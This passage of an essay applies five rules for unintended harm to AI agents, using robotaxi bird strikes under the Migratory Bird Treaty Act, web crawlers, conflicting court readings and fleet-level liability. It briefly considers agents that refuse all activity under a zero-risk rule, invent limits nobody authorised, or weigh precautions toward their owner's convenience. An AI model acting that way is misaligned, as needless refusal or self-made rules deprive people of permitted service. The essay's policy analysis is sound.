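| Five-mile trips | Low national rate | High national rate | Estimated city rate |
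|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013% | 0.051% | 0.011% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 40% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 74% | 99% | 68% |

The formula assumes that trips are independent. If birds die in clusters, for example because many cars pass the same flock, the chance of at least one death is lower, but the average number of deaths stays the same.

The city rate comes from *Novel approach to estimating avian mortality from vehicle–bird collisions on U.S. roads* (Rabie, Welsch and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 89 employees of WEST, an environmental consultancy, to record every bird they hit while driving, and they hit 125 in about 2.3 million kilometres. The researchers estimated 60 collisions per million kilometres on smaller rural roads and 14 (about 23 per million miles) in towns and suburbs. Rural roads carry 31 percent of American traffic, so a fleet that stays in the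 city should kill fewer birds per mile than the average vehicle.

The evidence for this is thin because the drivers hit only three birds in towns. The urban rate could be anywhere from 6 to 71 birds per million miles, and drivers may not have noticed every bird they hit. On any reading, the Act also does not protect 19 of the 125 birds, which were ring-necked pheasants or house sparrows, both introduced species.

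Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the city rate, its cars would have killed about 6,100 birds over that distance, with a range of about 1,700 to 19,000. This is a guess based on human drivers, because Waymo's published safety figures cover injuries to people, not birds.

### A limit on each trip and a limit on the fleet

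Suppose a developer forbids its cars from taking any trip with more than a 0.1 percent chance of killing a bird. Every trip in the table is allowed, and the fleet could run for a century without breaking the rule.

Now suppose the developer forbids any *plan* with more than a 5 percent chance of killing a bird. At the city rate, a plan to make 455 five-mile trips reaches that limit. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If the average ride is five miles, the fleet would reach the limit about every nine minutes. The limit on plans would therefore forbid Waymo's whole service, even though every trip is allowed under the limit on single trips.

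The limit on the plan is closer to what matters, but limiting the chance of at least one death is a bad rule. That chance is almost 100 percent for both 100,000 trips, which would kill about 11 birds, and 10 million, which would kill about 1,100. A limit on the expected number of deaths, *n* × *p*, would distinguish them. The developer would also have to set the period that counts as one plan, because otherwise a company could stay under the limit by starting a new plan every eight minutes.

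### The car under each rule

The zero-risk rule forbids the car from ever leaving the depot. This would save few birds, since the passenger would probably call a human-driven taxi, which can hit birds too. The rule makes sense only for acts that the agent's owner can give up with little loss and that nobody else will perform instead.

The foresight rule can give different answers for a single trip and a year of trips, just as Judge Babcock's test left a gap between one driver and a fleet of vans. One five-mile trip will probably kill nothing, but a company that provides half a million of them a week can foresee about 2,900 deaths a year. If the rule applies to the yearly total, every large fleet breaks it however carefully it drives, and the rule becomes almost as strict as the zero-risk rule.

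The aim rule clears the fleet completely. Suppose the routing software predicts that taking a road across a marsh would save thirty seconds a trip but kill 400 more birds a year than taking the main road (the figures are invented). The deaths are neither the software's goal nor a means to it, so the rule allows it to take the marsh road every time. A human driver on that road could at least plead ignorance, but the software would have predicted the deaths and given them no weight.

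Under the care rule, the cars would take the main road, because sparing 400 birds is worth an extra thirty seconds. The rule currently requires less in a city. Rabie and colleagues suggest that research into preventing collisions would be most useful on two-lane roads, so there may not yet be much that a city fleet clearly ought to do. Braking hard for every robin would be a poor precaution, because front-to-rear collisions already account for about half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, according to the company's figures. Slowing down beside a known roost at dusk would be better. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to decide which precautions are reasonable, and an agent that decides alone may well favour its owner's convenience.

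The permit rule would allow some harm and charge for it. At $100 a bird, roughly the most that BP paid after the Deepwater Horizon spill, a five-mile city trip would cost about one cent, and Waymo would owe roughly $290,000 a year. A regulator could charge by the mile, so that the company would have no reason to avoid finding carcasses. But a one-cent charge would not change anyone's route, so a permit would also need conditions on roads and speeds.

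No such permit exists for cars, and an agent can't issue one to itself. An agent told to stay within an authorised limit, when nobody has authorised one, must either stop or invent a limit. For now, only the care rule, of the five, lets the car make its trips while still giving some weight to bird deaths.

### Doing less harm than a human driver

A developer might prefer the simpler test of whether the car does less harm than the person it replaces. Waymo's cars do very well on this test when the harm is to people. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, supports this. Across about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, it found 81 percent fewer injury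 crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said these incidents caused no injuries or collisions. But similar incidents had led to restrictions in May, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety".

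The DMV's decision is easy to defend. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it does not address the department's concern about freeways. Even a better-than-human safety record that included freeways would not excuse driving into an active work zone.

A good average safety record is still a strong reason to let the fleet operate, since a ban would send passengers back to drivers who hurt more people, but it is a much weaker reason to overlook a particular harm that the company could have prevented. In bird law, the record would help a company applying for a permit, but it would not show that the company took reasonable care on the night in question.

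The result also depends on which human drivers the company chooses for comparison. Waymo's cars are in more injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta (0.81) than in Phoenix (0.56). Yet Waymo reports an 87 percent reduction in Atlanta and 71 percent in Phoenix, because the benchmark for human drivers is more than three times as high in Atlanta. A company could therefore raise its reported percentage by expanding into cities where people crash most.

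Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, would rather compare them with public transport, and cites Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, who found that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. The right comparison depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi almost certainly makes the streets safer if it replaces a drive home from a bar, but may not if it replaces a bus ride.

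None of this shows whether driverless cars kill fewer birds than human drivers do, because a car that is good at avoiding pedestrians may be no better than a person at avoiding birds. Even a lower death rate per mile wouldn't guarantee fewer deaths. If driverless cars killed 20 percent fewer birds per mile but cheap rides led people to travel 30 percent further, total deaths would rise by 4 percent.

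### A crawler and no statute

A web crawler can do harm without breaking any law, because reading public pages is ordinarily lawful, however much load it puts on a server. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that AI agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. That may be true, but it doesn't help much with a crawler that does harm lawfully. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* asks whether legal rules are too lenient or too strict to serve as a target for AI systems. The law looks too lenient for crawlers, while the widest reading of the bird Act is far too strict for cars.

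The lack of a statute is a bigger problem for the zero-risk rule than for the other four. Under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, one dead duck is enough for a crime, so the rule has a definite meaning. But no statute sets how much a page must slow down before the website is harmed. Every request uses some of a server's capacity, so a crawler that avoided all harm couldn't fetch any pages.

The aim rule again permits everything, because a crawler's goal is to collect pages and the server load is a byproduct.

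The foresight rule works better, but mainly against operators as a group. Operators now know that crawlers strain servers. But when 2,000 crawlers together demand twice what a site can supply, each operator can truthfully say that the site would have failed even without its crawler. Sending an operator a warning with a count of its own requests would make it harder for that operator to plead ignorance, as the Fish and Wildlife Service's letters did for wind companies, but the operator could still argue that its crawler didn't cause the failure.

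A crawler can follow the care rule without knowing about the other crawlers. It can fetch pages slowly, keep its copies and stop when the server starts to return errors. These precautions take little effort and would prevent much of the harm, but they don't guarantee that the site stays up. If all 2,000 crawlers halved their speed, they would still use the site's full capacity, and any human reader would overload it.

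The permit rule works better for websites than for birds, because those harmed can write the permit. A website's staff can decide how much crawling the site can bear, divide that among operators and charge for anything beyond it. Small volunteer projects may have nobody to do this, so they depend more on operators being careful. The limit also has to apply to all of an operator's crawlers combined, because an operator could get around a limit on each crawler by starting more of them.

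### Following the strictest court

When courts disagree about what a law means, an agent could follow the strictest reading. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those on humans, and should require developers to design agents that rigorously obey them. Rigorous obedience seems to favour the strictest reading. Following that reading makes sense for an oil tank, because a net to keep birds out costs little.

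The same advice would shut down a taxi fleet, because the strictest reading of the Act makes every fatal collision with a protected bird a crime. It would also make agents everywhere follow whichever court reads the law most broadly. The Second Circuit has no authority in Texas, so it is hard to see why a Texas company's software should follow its rulings there.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also warns that AI systems which never contest entrenched interpretations of the law might create new and perhaps harder problems. In the bird cases, for example, the Fifth Circuit had to decide what "take" means because CITGO had left its tanks open and then fought the charges. If cautious agents had run every refinery in Texas, they would have saved some ducks, but the court might never have considered the question, and a mistaken reading could have lasted indefinitely.

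However, nobody has to kill birds to get a court ruling. Conservation groups challenged the 2017 Interior opinion without waiting for a prosecution, and a company can sometimes ask a judge in advance what a statute means.

In an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe asked AI to follow only a defined set of laws. Somebody would have to decide whether the Migratory Bird Treaty Act belongs in that set, and which reading of it to use. The bird cases suggest a compromise, though this is an inference and not O'Keefe's proposal. An agent should follow the courts that have authority where it acts. If those courts haven't settled the question, it should take the strict reading when complying is easy, and ask a person when complying would mean giving up the activity.

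### A century without charges

Prosecutors have never charged motorists under the Act when their cars kill birds. An agent that learned the law from how prosecutors enforce it would conclude that killing birds with a car is legal.

That method would have failed badly in 1972. Prosecutors had shown little interest in oil companies for 54 years, so an agent could have concluded that open sludge pits were legal. Over the next three years, prosecutors charged several companies over such pits.

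Long inaction by officials is better evidence when they know about the conduct and have given a reason for tolerating it. Judge MacBride gave such a reason for drivers when he remarked that they can do little to save a bird, but it does not apply to a company that sets the speed and route of thousands of cars.

Delivery firms have also run large fleets for decades without being charged, which makes a prosecution of a robotaxi company unlikely. But a delivery firm has to persuade its drivers one by one, whereas a robotaxi company can change how every car behaves with a software update. The tolerance for these deaths developed around people who could do almost nothing to prevent them, so the more an operator can do, the less it can rely on that tolerance.

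### Notice in the logs

Waymo's cars carry sensors that detect even minor crashes. Suppose a fleet's sensors also record every bird the cars hit, but nobody at the company looks at the recordings. Under the Tenth Circuit's notice rule, the company's guilt depends on whether it knew, or should have known, that its cars were killing birds.

A company does not learn anything from a recording until a person or a program examines it, so it does not know everything its machines have stored. The argument for a rule that treats it as knowing is that the company chose the sensors, can search the files, and would search them at once if they might help it win a lawsuit. But that rule would give the company a reason to delete its files, just as the landowner in Denver had a reason to delete its agent's forecasts.

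In *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe listed a related problem as unsolved: how to get agents to recognise legal uncertainty without giving them a reason to stay ignorant of the law. A rule for unintended harm should also avoid rewarding ignorance of the facts. Again by inference, the reasonable-inspection standard suggested for oil operators would put a robotaxi company on notice once its software had identified a bird strike, or once an easy search would have found one. Software can search a fleet's logs far faster than people can, so the company would have a much weaker excuse for not looking than Dale Walker, the Kansas oil operator, who would have had to open his heater-treaters by hand.

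A company that keeps good records would still be at a disadvantage against rivals that keep none, unless every operator has to keep the same records. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and the other companies do not. Cruise's vehicles had 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police and Zoox's had 10, but without the mileage nobody can tell which fleet was safer. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to report their vehicles' mileage.

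### Thousands of copies

The state treated the three Waymo cars that entered the closure near Burlingame as evidence about the whole fleet, whereas it would have treated three human taxi drivers as having made separate mistakes. The California rules take the same approach. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to send a notice to its manufacturer, and the DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed and location. In *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a DMV spokesperson explains that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". Waymo also treated the problem as one its cars shared. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, it recalled 4,000 cars after 13 incidents at closed construction zones.

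This is the right way to deal with a fault in shared software. One person's mistake is weak evidence about what the next driver will do, but another car with the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same closure, so the harm is likely to come in clusters.

Two hypothetical cases suggest that control is a better test than shared software of who should answer for harm that builds up gradually. If two rival landowners use copies of the same model and each copy drains a pond, holding each landowner responsible for both ponds would be unfair, because neither controls the other's. If one landowner uses two different models to manage two ponds, she is responsible for both because she controls both, although the agents have nothing in common. A court or regulator should therefore add together all the trips, tanks or requests that one owner could change by a single decision.

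Under this test, a company with 10,000 robotaxis counts as one actor and 10,000 self-employed taxi drivers count as 10,000 actors, even if the robotaxis and the taxis kill the same number of birds. It seems fair to ask more of the company, though this looks unequal, because it could spare hundreds of birds by changing one routing rule and no single taxi driver could.

Control would also have to include indirect control. Otherwise a company that planned 10,000 trips could divide them among a hundred subsidiaries. Each subsidiary would have about a 1 percent chance of killing a bird, so it would stay under a 5 percent limit that the company as a whole would exceed.
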